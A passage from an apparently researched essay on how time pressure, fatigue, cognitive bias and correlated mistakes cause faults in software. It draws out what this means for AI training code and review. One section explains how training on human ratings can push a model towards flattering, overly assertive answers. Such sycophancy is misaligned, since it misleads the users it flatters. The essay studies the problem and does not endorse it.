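Every student's bias score was above zero, but the hurried group showed no more bias than the other (p = .87). The deadline did create pressure, which the hurried group rated at a median of 83 out of 100 and the other group at 55. The unhurried students had twice the time and produced 197 valid tests, compared with the hurried group's 174, but 21 of the 23 extra tests only confirmed the requirements.

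This null result is weak evidence that deadlines are harmless. After one exclusion, each group had only 21 students, and both groups designed so few inconsistent tests that pressure could hardly have reduced the number further. A positive score also doesn't have to reflect a bias, since a tester with half an hour may sensibly begin with what the requirements specify.

Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023), in *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, repeated the experiment three times and pooled the results with those from Oulu. In the pooled data, time pressure significantly increased confirmation bias. Results differed between sites, and none of the site features the team examined explained the difference. Even so, the pooled result should replace the first experiment's null result. It also agrees with Salman's earlier interviews with 12 practitioners, which identified time pressure as a major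 source of the bias.

*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a systematic review by Kuutila and colleagues, includes experiments in which time pressure also had benefits. In one on manual testing, testers under pressure achieved less in total but more for the time they spent. In another, pressure shortened maintenance work on undocumented programs by 20% but made no difference when documentation was available. People choosing software to buy focused more on high-level topics under pressure and more on details without it. They searched best when they were both under pressure and required to write down their reasons. Pressure also made people less willing to continue a troubled project, which could help a team that has already spent heavily on a failing training run.

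These experiments suggest that people under time pressure trade thoroughness for speed in some tasks, but they do not show that hurry always lowers quality. The trade may be reasonable for a web page that a developer can correct the next day, but not for work where a fault will shape months of training. Time pressure may also cause more errors in complex tasks than in simple ones, but *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (2017) lists this as a hypothesis that needed more evidence from software work. Cutting a class exercise from about 45 minutes to 30 applies too little pressure to test HEART's maximum factor of 11.

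### Faults in the last file

Code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it enters the main program, is a common safeguard against these errors, but reviewers have limited attention too. Tools such as GitHub list the changed files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues tested whether reviewers are more likely to miss faults in the last file. They asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change of five short Java files, and hid one fault in the first file and another in the last. They swapped the positions of the two faulty files for a randomly chosen group of participants.

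One fault was an unchecked corner case. The documentation listed a discount for membership levels 2 to 4, but the code left out level 2. The other fault was a missing "break" statement, which made the program continue into the next instruction and double the shipping cost to the UK.

| Hidden fault | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
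| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The detection rate for the corner case fell from 61% to 36% when it was in the last position, so the odds of detection (the number of reviewers who found it divided by the number who missed it) were 64% lower. The difference for the missing break could easily be chance (p = .35).

Fregnan and colleagues suggest that position affected detection of the corner case more because reviewers had to compare the code with its documentation, while a missing break is a familiar pattern that they can spot without understanding the rest. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. On a rough calculation, the two effects differ by only slightly more than one standard error, so position may well matter for both faults. If the explanation is right, it is bad news for reviewers of reward code, where a fault often looks normal unless the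 reviewer knows what the developer intended.

Reviewers had the first file visible on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Attention can evidently fade within one short review, even without lost sleep or a long working day. Reviewers were also poor judges of this effect, as 73% said afterwards that the position of the corner case had not influenced whether they found it. This is a reason for caution about surveys that ask developers what causes their errors.

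Records from real projects show a similar pattern. Fregnan and colleagues found that later files in pull requests (proposed changes) to 138 Java projects on GitHub received fewer comments, even after allowing for the number of changed lines and whether the file contained tests. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) points out that review activity is not the same as effectiveness, since a file can attract few comments because it has few faults. The controlled experiment avoids this problem because the researchers knew where the faults were. It suggests that showing the riskiest file first would be an easy precaution. In alphabetical order, a reviewer of a training program would reach data.py before reward.py, even if reward.py is riskier.

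### From an afternoon to months of work

An experiment of an hour or two can show that a condition causes errors, but the harm over a project also depends on how often the condition occurs and what happens to the errors afterwards. A developer who goes without sleep one night in fifty and achieves half as much the next day loses only 1% of their output. But if a fault from that day gets into a long training run, it may do far more harm than the lost half-day. We can't tell how likely that is from the Italian experiment, because the researchers counted failures after 90 minutes, before any colleague or later test could have caught them.

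Laboratory results may overstate the harm in practice, since a tired developer can often postpone a delicate change or ask someone to check it, and the students could not. The results may also understate the harm if the effects of short nights accumulate or if people don't notice their work getting worse. Records of late-night commits can help show how often developers work tired, and trials of shorter shifts can help show whether rest reduces errors over weeks.

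Some errors are hard to study in a laboratory session. The Pig Latin students had written requirements, and the researchers could prepare 13 checks because they knew the right answers. A developer choosing a training objective may have neither written requirements nor a known right answer, so a mistaken choice is difficult to score even in principle.

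## Experiments on biased judgement and shared mistakes

Researchers can detect a bias in judgement even when nobody knows the right answer, by changing something that should make no difference, such as a number mentioned in passing, and checking whether people's judgements shift with it. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (Mohanani, Salman and colleagues, 2017) reviews 65 articles from 1990 to 2016 on biases among software developers. The articles covered 37 biases very unevenly. Anchoring appeared in 26 articles, confirmation bias in 23 and overconfidence in 16. Only two dealt with a social bias, the bandwagon effect (going along with what others already believe), although developers make many of their decisions in teams. For most of the 37 biases, nobody had studied either causes or effects.

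Mohanani and colleagues also found little research on remedies. They cite a sequence of four from the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff: a general warning, a description of the bias, personal feedback and a long course of training. The first three rarely work, and the training is expensive. The alternative is to change the task instead of the person. In planning poker, for example, team members choose their estimates privately and reveal them together, so nobody can anchor on the first one.

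### Anchors and expected results

Løhre and Jørgensen (2016) tested anchoring on professional developers in *Numerical anchors and their strong effects on software development effort estimates*. Science Norway reports that 381 developers took part and that one task was to estimate the work needed for a searchable library system on the web. The researchers asked one group whether it would take less than ten hours. These developers rejected that figure and estimated 30 hours, but a control group given no figure estimated more. *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* (2018) reports an anchoring effect of about 1.2 standard deviations. A workshop on biases reduced the effect but did not remove it.

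Effects of this size may not carry over to commercial work. *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates* (Aranda, 2011) reviews an experiment in which Jørgensen and Grimstad paid 46 outsourcing companies to estimate the same five projects. Irrelevant and misleading information affected these estimates much less than it had in laboratories. A modest effect could still matter, because a low estimate leads to a short deadline and, in HEART, a shortage of time is one of the strongest causes of error.

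Anchors can also affect how developers judge code. *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020) describes an experiment that showed people a score for how easy code was to understand, to test whether it would sway their own ratings. *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (2022) tests a subtler anchor, a description that people read before they see the code. Reviewers at AI companies routinely read such descriptions. A note calling a change "refactoring, no effect on behaviour" might well make a reversed sign harder to notice, though neither experiment tested that.

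Confirmation bias could affect which errors people find in their own code. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, tested this on 1,065 applicants for research positions at the World Bank. The applicants read about six real trials in which teaching matched to pupils' level had raised test scores, then analysed invented data from a similar programme. A file that came with the data explained that 99 meant a missing score. The researchers gave about half of the applicants, chosen at random, data in which treating 99 as a real score produced a gain of roughly 0.15 standard deviations, as the earlier trials had led them to expect. For the others, the same mistake produced a loss of about the same size. The correct answer was close to zero for everyone.

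Among the 805 applicants who had shown they could run the analysis, 7.6% noticed the error when the result looked right and 8.6% when it looked wrong. Chance could easily explain that difference (p = .61). Ferman and Finamor nevertheless conclude that people are 20% more likely to detect an error when the result is unexpected. That conclusion depends on a second comparison, which they had not planned in advance. Every applicant did a second analysis in which the misleading result pointed the other way, and the researchers counted those who noticed the error only then. By a rough count, that was about eight people in one group and two in the other. Combining both comparisons gives a difference of 1.4 percentage points (p = .0498), which is 18% of the 7.6% baseline. With all control variables included, the p-value rises to .059.

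This is only weak evidence for the bias. It is much clearer that over nine in ten applicants missed the error, even when the result contradicted everything they had just read. Applicants with better coding skills caught it more often, but they showed no sign of being misled less by an expected result. If the bias is real, it would skew the errors that remain in AI evaluations. A developer who expects a model to be safe would be less likely to find a fault that makes the model look safe than one that makes it look dangerous.

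### Biased engineers or biased data

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) studied how developers' judgement affects the algorithms they build. About 400 machine-learning engineers each built an algorithm to predict people's mathematics scores from the biographical details on a job application, then applied it to 20,000 people who were not in the training data. These people had all taken a standard mathematics test, so the researchers could compare the 8.2 million predictions with real scores. About 80% of the engineers were taking a machine-learning bootcamp at a university and had an average of 1.2 years of work experience. The rest were freelancers with an average of almost four years.

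The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four conditions. When they registered the trial, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) described the skewed training data as a "dataset of convenience", with a selection bias against women that matched stereotypes about who is good at mathematics.

| Training data | Help for the engineer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed | None | Baseline for comparison |
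| Representative | None | Less bias, and more hours of work |
| Skewed | A reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, but little of the gain came from less bias |
| Skewed | The reminder and a plain guide to correcting skewed samples | Less bias from engineers who understood the guide, but most did not follow it |

All the engineers received grades or prizes that depended on how accurately they predicted the scores of a representative group. The researchers also varied the reward for accuracy within each condition.

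One measure of bias was an audit in which the engineers' algorithms scored the same person twice, with only the gender changed:

$$\Delta_i = f(x_i, \text{female}) - f(x_i, \text{male})$$

Here $f$ is the engineer's algorithm and $x_i$ is everything else on person $i$'s application. If $\Delta_i$ is zero, gender itself makes no difference to the prediction. The algorithm could still underrate women through details correlated with gender, such as occupation, so the comparison with real scores is also needed.

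Cowgill and colleagues conclude that biased predictions came mostly from biased training data. However, engineers with representative data also worked longer and responded more to rewards, and this extra effort accounted for a third of the benefit of better data. Presumably work seems more worthwhile when the data is good enough for it to improve the model. A team with poor data may therefore build a worse model partly because its members put less effort into it.

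The result for reminders makes more sense if we split up the prediction error. For a given person, the average squared error is

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

where bias is how far the predictions are off on average, variance is how much they scatter around that average, and noise is what no algorithm could predict. The reminder improved accuracy mainly by reducing variance. The engineers seem to have worked more carefully in general without correcting the problem they had been warned about. This fits Fischhoff's low opinion of warnings, and it means that a manager who looked only at overall accuracy would overestimate what the reminder had done for fairness.

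The technical guide did worse than the reminder alone because most engineers didn't understand it. Those who understood it did reduce bias, but this doesn't show that better teaching would help the others as much. The researchers randomly chose who received the guide, but they couldn't randomly choose who understood it, and engineers who can understand a paper on sample correction may be better at the task anyway.

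The conclusion that data matters more than programmers also depends on how the experiment was designed. The researchers chose how skewed the data would be, but they didn't control how much the engineers recruited from the bootcamp and the freelance market differed from one another. With milder skew or more prejudiced engineers, the data might have mattered less relative to the programmers. The engineers also had to use the dataset they were given, whereas AI developers usually choose, collect or filter their own data. A skewed dataset in a real project can itself be a developer's mistake, so developers can still be responsible for biased models despite the experiment's result.

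### Errors that engineers share

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased code. But prediction errors were correlated within demographic groups, particularly by gender, so two men were more likely to be wrong about the same people than a man and a woman were.

This matters to anyone who averages two predictions. If two engineers' errors have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ (which from here on stands for correlation), the variance of the averaged error is

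$$\frac{\sigma^2 (1+\rho)}{2}$$

Averaging two engineers' predictions halves the error variance if their errors are uncorrelated, but does nothing if the correlation is 1, because both make the same error each time. Cowgill and colleagues describe men's and women's predictions as equally accurate and uncorrelated with each other, so averaging across a mixed pair would come close to halving the variance. Their workshop paper doesn't give the correlation within each gender, so we can't calculate how much worse an all-male pair would do. The finding supports mixed teams because errors differ between people, even if female engineers are no less biased than male ones.

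### Raters' preferences as a training objective

Averaging more people's judgements can't remove an error they all share. This is a problem when developers train models on human preferences, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. A preference that most labellers have becomes part of the grader's score, and reinforcement learning can amplify it.

Suppose labellers compare two equally accurate answers and choose the one that agrees with the user 55% of the time. Developers commonly fit a grader so that a difference of $d$ between two scores predicts a choice with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$. A preference of 55% then corresponds to $d = \ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.2$. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ moves the model towards the point where

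$$\frac{\text{odds of the agreeable answer after training}}{\text{odds before training}} = e^{d/\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4. A model that began by giving the two answers equally often would end up giving the agreeable one 88% of the time. With $\beta$ at 1, it would do so only 55% of the time, matching the labellers. Real training may stop well short of this point, but it would still push the model toward the agreeable answer. Collecting more labels wouldn't help, since it would only make the estimate of 55% more precise.

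In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used language models to produce answers that were more or less assertive and asked people to mark the errors. The tone affected how many factual errors people thought they saw, and assertive answers seemed more accurate than they were. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive. If so, the training would make errors harder for annotators to spot.

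Users have similar preferences. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with an AI model that either flattered them or did not. Those who talked to the flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the conflict, but they rated its answers higher in quality. The experiment did not train a model on these ratings, but a company that used such ratings as a reward would be training its model to flatter, even if users rated sincerely and the code had no errors.

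### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Safety engineers have long hoped that independent work would protect against individual mistakes. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write the same program separately and the system acts on the majority output. If two of three programs are right, the third does no harm. The method depends on different programmers making different mistakes, an assumption Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

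Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from the same specification, which researchers had corrected after an earlier experiment, and were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million more inputs and compared the 241 results per input with those of a carefully checked reference program.

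Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of inputs. To find out how often several programs should fail together by chance, Knight and Leveson took each program's own failure rate $p_i$ and calculated

$$P_0 = \prod_{i=1}^{27} (1-p_i), \qquad P_1 = P_0 \sum_{i=1}^{27} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}, \qquad P_{\text{more}} = 1 - P_0 - P_1$$

If the programs failed independently at their observed rates, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 127 of a million inputs. Knight and Leveson found 1,255 such inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. The difference is about a hundred standard deviations, so they rejected the assumption of independence.

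Majority voting would still have helped. Based on the failure counts for all 2,925 possible groups of three programs, at least two of the three fail on an average of about 37 inputs in a million. A single program fails on 702, so voting reduces failures by a factor of 19. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about one in a million, so anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated the risk more than thirtyfold.

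The faults help explain why failures coincided. A typical unshared fault was a wrong index, `y[i]` where the programmer needed `y[j]`, which is a slip in Reason's sense. The shared faults were mostly subtler, and the following two examples are what Reason calls mistakes. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by looking at the angle they form at one of the points. The line is straight if the angle is either 180 degrees or zero, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but not with the limited precision of the program's comparisons.

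About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They also suggest that compilers and tests remove random faults but leave those caused by common misconceptions. Both explanations could be true. The second is worrying for AI developers because, with better testing, shared faults would make up a larger proportion of the faults that remain.

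The software researcher Fuqun Huang has looked for psychological patterns behind such coincidences. One is the post-completion error, in which someone achieves the main goal and forgets a small step that should follow, such as taking the original out of a photocopier. Huang found that some programmers who worked separately on the same task omitted the same final step. This kind of error is a lapse, so programmers can make the same mistake without sharing a misconception.

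Knight and Leveson acknowledge the experiment's limits. The programs had at most about a thousand lines, most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees, and other applications might give different results. Different training doesn't seem to have prevented shared mistakes, since the common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed appeared in programs from both universities. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it.

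Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that tests cannot establish whether programs for the most critical systems fail independently, because the required failure rates are too low. The question has become practical again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have started to generate many programs from one specification. If the same model writes all of them, there is even less reason to expect independent faults than there was with 27 students.

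### What a second reviewer adds

The same reasoning applies when two people review a change to a training program. Suppose each of them misses a share $p$ of the faults, and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$. The share that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

The $p^2$ term is the probability that both reviewers miss a fault if their misses are independent, and the remaining term is the covariance of the two misses. If each reviewer misses 20% of faults independently, 4% get past both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12% get past both, three times as many. The second reviewer then misses 60% of the faults that the first missed.

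The correlation of 0.5 is an illustration, and none of these experiments measured it for reviewers of AI code. But reviewers can reach it without talking to each other or having similar backgrounds. Suppose a quarter of the faults are hard, and each of two reviewers misses 69% of those and about 4% of the rest. Even if they work independently on every fault, each will miss 20% overall and both will miss the same 12%.

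A small correlation between the mistakes of two checks matters most when each check is very reliable. If each check misses one fault in a thousand and their misses are independent, both will miss one fault in a million. A correlation of 0.02, which is about the size found in Knight and Leveson's programs if all are treated as equally reliable, raises this to 21 in a million. Two reviewers with excellent individual records may therefore provide much less protection together than one would expect from those records.

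A team can estimate how often two reviewers miss the same faults by planting known faults in a change and recording which ones each reviewer finds. If both keep missing the same kind of fault, a third person who reads the code the same way will probably miss it too. It may be more useful to run the code on an input with a known answer, such as three points on a line with the angle at zero.

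## Observations of developers at work

Experiments with planted faults and invented data don't show how often bias or lack of sleep causes errors in an ordinary working week. To find out, researchers have to watch developers at work or go through records of that work. These studies are more realistic than experiments, but the researchers can't control who is tired and often don't know what the right answer was.

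### An hour with ten developers

In *A Tale from the Trenches*, Chattopadhyay, Nelson and colleagues (2020) watched ten developers at an American software startup do routine work for up to an hour each. Six had two years' experience or less. All ten thought aloud while one researcher sat beside them taking notes and a second followed the recording from another room.

The team split the recordings into 2,084 actions, such as reading a file, editing code or running a program, and judged whether each one involved a cognitive bias. They started from the 37 biases in the review by Mohanani and colleagues, found 28 of them, and sorted these into ten groups. By their count, 953 actions (45.7%) involved at least one bias.

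A bias can also save time, so the team looked for harm by counting the actions that developers later had to undo, redo or discard. These made up 80% of the biased actions (759 of 953) and 31% of the others (345 of 1,131). Some actions appear in more than one row below because the team could assign several biases to the same action.

| Group of biases | What the developer does | Actions | Undone |
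|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation | Holds on to a first assumption despite contrary evidence | 477 | 428 |
| Convenience | Takes the quickest or simplest route | 245 | 198 |
| Preconceptions | Chooses by a mental model formed beforehand | 115 | 69 |
| Ownership | Prefers what he or she made or already has | 77 | 65 |
| Subconscious action | Leaves the judgement to a tool or website | 76 | 76 |
| Optimism | Trusts a solution too early | 73 | 72 |
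| Resort to default | Keeps whatever is already there | 62 | 62 |
| Blissful ignorance | Assumes all is well despite signs to the contrary | 44 | 43 |
| Memory bias | Uses what comes to mind first | 43 | 33 |
| Superficial selection | Chooses by appearance | 8 | 8 |

In one case of fixation, a developer kept rewriting a query and didn't notice that his programming environment had stopped working. After restarting it, he had to try all five versions again.

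The abstract of the reprint, *Cognitive Biases in Software Development* (Chattopadhyay, Nelson and colleagues, 2022), mistakenly puts the share of biased actions at about 70%. About 70% of the actions that developers later undid involved a bias, but the share of all actions is still 45.7%.

### Judging a bias from outside

An observer can't easily tell from a single action whether a developer is biased, because a bias is a systematic deviation. Løhre and Jørgensen could detect anchoring because groups of developers who had seen different numbers gave different estimates. Someone watching one developer has no second group for comparison. A developer who tries eight variations of a command may be sticking with a bad idea, or may have sensibly started with the most likely cause and been wrong.

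The coders also knew the outcome of each action. They may call ten minutes spent on an idea fixation if the idea fails, but determination if it works. This alone would produce a strong association between bias and undone work. Developers undid all 146 actions in three of the groups, as we would expect if the coders had recognised those biases partly by their results. Coders could avoid this problem by judging each action from a recording that stops before the outcome, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe no such precaution.

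The researchers mostly tested the reliability of how they classified actions, which is easier than identifying biases. Three coders independently classified samples of actions as reading, editing and so on. Their agreement was high, at 0.80 to 0.88 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For the biases, three of the researchers discussed the cases until they agreed. This may well have improved the coding, but it does not show how often a different team would see the same bias.

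Instruments do not yet solve the problem of detecting bias. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (Alebachew and Brown, 2024) proposes detecting it from where reviewers look on the screen. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which Boonprakong and colleagues recorded eye movements, skin conductance and brain activity while people read statements that agreed or disagreed with their opinions. The best classifier built from these signals was right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a trivial rule. Researchers who hear a developer thinking aloud have much more information, but the result gives little reason to think that bias produces obvious signs.

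The 2,084 actions also came from only ten people at one company, which is a small sample for a claim about developers in general. One developer wrongly believed that a query's syntax was causing an error, and he eventually undid 91 actions because of this belief, 12% of all the biased actions that developers undid. The team's significance tests nevertheless treat the actions as separate observations, and a test on working time treats each second as one.

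### Undone work and lasting faults

The amount of work developers undo is mainly a measure of lost time. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' counts of seconds imply that developers spent 37% of their time on biased actions that they later undid, but the paper gives 34.51% for the same fraction and then describes the loss as approximately 25%. Developers undid 53% of all their actions, which suggests that the definition of an undone action is broad. Reading a page of documentation that turns out not to help can count as one, though a developer often can't know this in advance.

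Errors that nobody undoes are more worrying for safety. The team counted 194 biased actions that developers left in place. These may have been harmless, helpful or faulty, but we can't tell which from an hour of observation, because nobody followed the code afterwards.

Two of the undone cases show how an error might survive. One developer moved some files while rearranging a large module. His editor showed no warnings, so he thought he had finished, and he learned that some file paths were out of date only when errors appeared at run time. The OpenAI developer who reversed a reward while refactoring got no such error. In the other case, a developer started her tests and began adding code to the shared repository without looking at the results, because she expected an email when the tests ended. No email came, and when she checked, she found that the test data needed updating. This is a small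 example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or lack of output, without sufficient checking.

Developers may also misjudge which biases affect them. Chattopadhyay and colleagues asked 16 developers, most of them at the same startup, how often each group of biases occurs. Memory bias ranked first, with 81% calling it frequent, although the observers had attributed only 43 actions to it. The developers rated subconscious action as less common than the observers had found it. Either the developers or the observers could be wrong, but people can hardly be expected to report actions they don't notice.

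### Tracing a fault to its commit

Version control provides far more observations. Each time developers save a change to a project's history, the system records a commit with the changed lines, the author and the time. In *Do Time of Day and Developer Experience Affect Commit Bugginess?*, Eyolfson, Tan and Lam (2011) used these records to find out when developers introduce faults. They studied 222,332 commits to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and 31,098 to the database system PostgreSQL.

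Nobody labels a commit as faulty when making it, so the researchers worked backwards from repairs:

1. They searched the commit messages for the word "fix".
2. They listed the lines that each fix changed, ignoring comments.
3. They used the command `git blame` to find the commit that had last changed those lines, and marked that commit as faulty.

In the example, Bob writes `if (i <= 128)` and Alice later corrects it to `if (i < 128)`. The command shows that the old line came from Bob's commit, so the method counts that commit as faulty and records the hour he made it. If a fix only adds a line, there is no old version to trace, so the method attributes the fault to whoever wrote the line above. This is a particular weakness for lapses, because a developer who forgets a step may leave no line to trace.

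This method classed 25.5% of the Linux commits and 23.7% of the PostgreSQL commits as faulty. The faults lasted an average of 1.38 years in Linux and 3.07 years in PostgreSQL before someone fixed them. The method can count correct code as faulty, because developers may call a change a fix when they are only adapting the code to new requirements or to changes in other programs.

### Commits after midnight

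Eyolfson and colleagues conclude that commits made between midnight and 4 a.m. are faulty more often than average, and those made between 7 a.m. and noon less often. In *Correlations between Bugginess and Time-Based Commit Characteristics*, Eyolfson, Tan and Lam (2014) added the Xorg display server to the projects studied, corrected for the number of comparisons and reached much the same conclusion.

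The hourly results from 2011 are less consistent. In Linux, the excess is clear from midnight to three, but the hour from three to four does not differ significantly from the overall share (p = .197). In PostgreSQL, the first hour after midnight does not differ significantly either (p = .245). Only the hours from one to three are clearly worse in both projects.

The effect also looks small beside HEART's factor, which makes errors 2.4 times as likely at three in the morning as at four in the afternoon. If that factor applied to whole commits, a 25% share of commits with errors in the afternoon would rise to about 60% at night. In Linux, neither hour differed significantly from the average. This doesn't refute HEART, because a commit records when work ended, not when the developer made the error. In PostgreSQL, someone other than the author commits most changes, so the recorded time may be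 when a reviewer was working.

The 2011 paper is inconsistent about the cause. Eyolfson and colleagues write that they have found a correlation and will not speculate about the reason for it, but in the next paragraph they suggest that tired developers miss corner cases. Fatigue is a natural guess, but two other explanations need to be ruled out first.

One is that different people commit at night. In Linux, developers with under two years on the project made about half of the commits. About 30% of their commits were faulty, compared with 21% for developers with longer experience, and they did more of their work between midnight and two. If newcomers made 70% of the commits in some hour, the faulty share would be

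$$0.7 \times 30\% + 0.3 \times 21\% \approx 27.3\%$$

instead of the usual 25.5%, without anyone being tired. The researchers checked for this by plotting the two groups separately, and the excess after midnight appeared in both. That is a good answer as far as experience goes. It doesn't cover other differences, such as who works on the hardest parts of the kernel or who contributes after a full day in another job. Even regular hours are no guarantee of good code. The 49 Linux developers who made at least 85% of their commits between eight and four on weekdays had a slightly higher faulty share than average. Comparing each developer's night commits with the same person's daytime commits would be a stronger test.

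(The gap between newcomers and experienced developers is itself probably too wide. Experienced developers' commits tend to be more recent, so there has been less time for anyone to find the faults in them.)

The other explanation is that the tracing goes wrong. Prechelt and Pepper (2014), in *Why software repositories are not used for defect-insertion circumstance analysis more often*, examined why researchers make so little use of these records to study how faults arise, and unreliable tracing would be a good reason. Eyolfson and colleagues checked the first step, identifying fixes, by hand on 200 commits per project. About 87% of the commits they had identified as fixes were fixes, and they had found a little over 70% of all fixes. They did not systematically check the last step, which identifies the commit that introduced the bug. Rodríguez-Pérez, Germán and Gonzalez-Barahona tested four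 algorithms of this type against bugs whose origin they had established by hand, and true positives never exceeded 63%. Some of the bugs did not come from any change to the source code, so there was no bug-introducing commit to find.

Whether such errors matter depends on how they are spread over the day. Let $t$ be the true share of faulty commits in some hour, $s$ the share of those that the method marks, and $f$ the share of sound commits that it marks by mistake. Then

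$$\text{measured share} = f + (s - f)\,t$$

If $s$ and $f$ are the same at every hour, tracing errors make the measured difference between night and day smaller than the true one, but can't create a difference. But $f$ may well be higher at hours when commits are larger, because a large commit has more lines that a later fix might touch. Suppose that $t$ is 25% and $s$ is 70% at every hour, while $f$ is 10% by day and 15% at night because people finish large changes in the evening. The measured share then rises from 25% by day to about 29% at night, although night commits are no worse. Eyolfson and colleagues recorded the size of each commit, but their hourly shares for 2011 don't account for it.

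The worst day for commits differs between projects, which is another reason for caution. In an earlier study of Eclipse and Mozilla that used a similar tracing method, Śliwerski and colleagues found that Friday's commits were the most likely to introduce faults. In Linux the worst day was Monday and the best was Sunday, while in PostgreSQL Sunday was noticeably worse than average. The pattern after midnight is more consistent. It is a sensible reason to reread a late change in the morning, but only weak evidence that tiredness causes the faults.

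### Fatigue as developers report it

Researchers can't identify who was tired from commit times, so some have surveyed developers. Sarkar and Parnin's *Mental fatigue during programming tasks* reports a survey in which 66% of developers reported severe problems with fatigue and 59% reported frequent ones. They described reduced motivation and more difficulty with mentally demanding tasks. That difficulty fits poorly with the idea that tiredness mainly harms simple attention, though people may notice trouble with a hard problem more readily than a missed typo.

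The survey makes it likely that fatigue is common among developers, which the experiment with sleepless students could not show. It doesn't measure how many extra faults tired developers leave in their code. Sarkar and Parnin also observed developers at work and suggest that fatigue could be detected from how long developers stay focused, how they type, how many errors they make and whether their code triggers more quality warnings. A company could use these signals to suggest a break, but it would need to compare them with faults confirmed later before treating them as a measure of risk.

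### Long weeks at AI companies

In 2026 the BBC spoke to current and former staff of AI companies, and TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs harder, not easier* (2026) summarises its report. Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said that major pushes can mean working more than 90 hours a week for weeks at a time. A former technical employee of OpenAI had worked at least 70 hours most weeks, and went in at weekends to catch up or check that nothing had broken. Neither company responded to the BBC's requests for comment.

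These accounts agree with earlier ones. Olson and Bobrowsky's *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (2025) reported that top researchers and executives at the biggest laboratories regularly worked 80 to 100 hours a week. PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, adds that many of these workers said they chose these hours, which may make the hours easier to bear but doesn't make up for lost sleep.

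People who test the models are under strain too. The Financial Times reported that several employees of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had gone on sick leave because of stress. Kommersant's Russian summary of that report, *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления* (2026), lists among the causes a tight schedule for testing unreleased models and worry about how quickly the technology was spreading. Kommersant argues that when experienced testers are absent, there is less capacity for independent checks just when companies are releasing models faster. That is plausible, and the reduced capacity would be a problem even if the remaining testers made no more errors than before.

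All of these reports rest on what people told journalists, and none of them measures faults. We can't infer a typical week from them, since exhausted employees may be more willing to talk and a "major push" is by definition unusual. They also don't show how much anyone slept. Ninety hours is almost 13 hours a day, seven days a week, which leaves eight hours for sleep and about three for everything else, though many people would presumably sleep less. Someone who lost two hours a night for three weeks would be 42 hours short. HEART multiplies errors by 1.2 for every 24 hours of lost sleep, so that person would make about 1.4 times as many errors, if the rule holds for sleep lost in small portions. HEART's maximum factor for the shortage of time that causes the long hours is 11, so the deadline may do more harm than the tiredness.

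An AI company could investigate this with its own records by comparing the faults each engineer introduces during a push with those from the same engineer's quieter weeks. The comparison would still be imperfect, because teams may search harder for faults just before a release and the work itself may be more difficult. Faults can also cause long hours. Amin Shali, a former Google engineer, told the BBC that internal systems had begun to fail more often and that engineers often had to work through the night as a result. Those nights would appear beside the failures in a company's records whether or not tiredness had caused any of them, so the researchers would need to establish when each fault entered the system, not only when someone noticed it.

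## Surveys of faults in machine-learning code, data and benchmarks

Outside researchers rarely see a company's fault records, but developers discuss thousands of faults in public. In a fault survey, researchers collect these discussions and the fixes that followed, sometimes interview developers, and sort the faults into categories. Usually two people label each case separately, settle their disagreements and continue until new cases fit the existing categories. The resulting list helps testers know what to look for, but it is a weaker guide to how often each fault occurs because it leaves out faults nobody noticed.

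### Public reports and interviews

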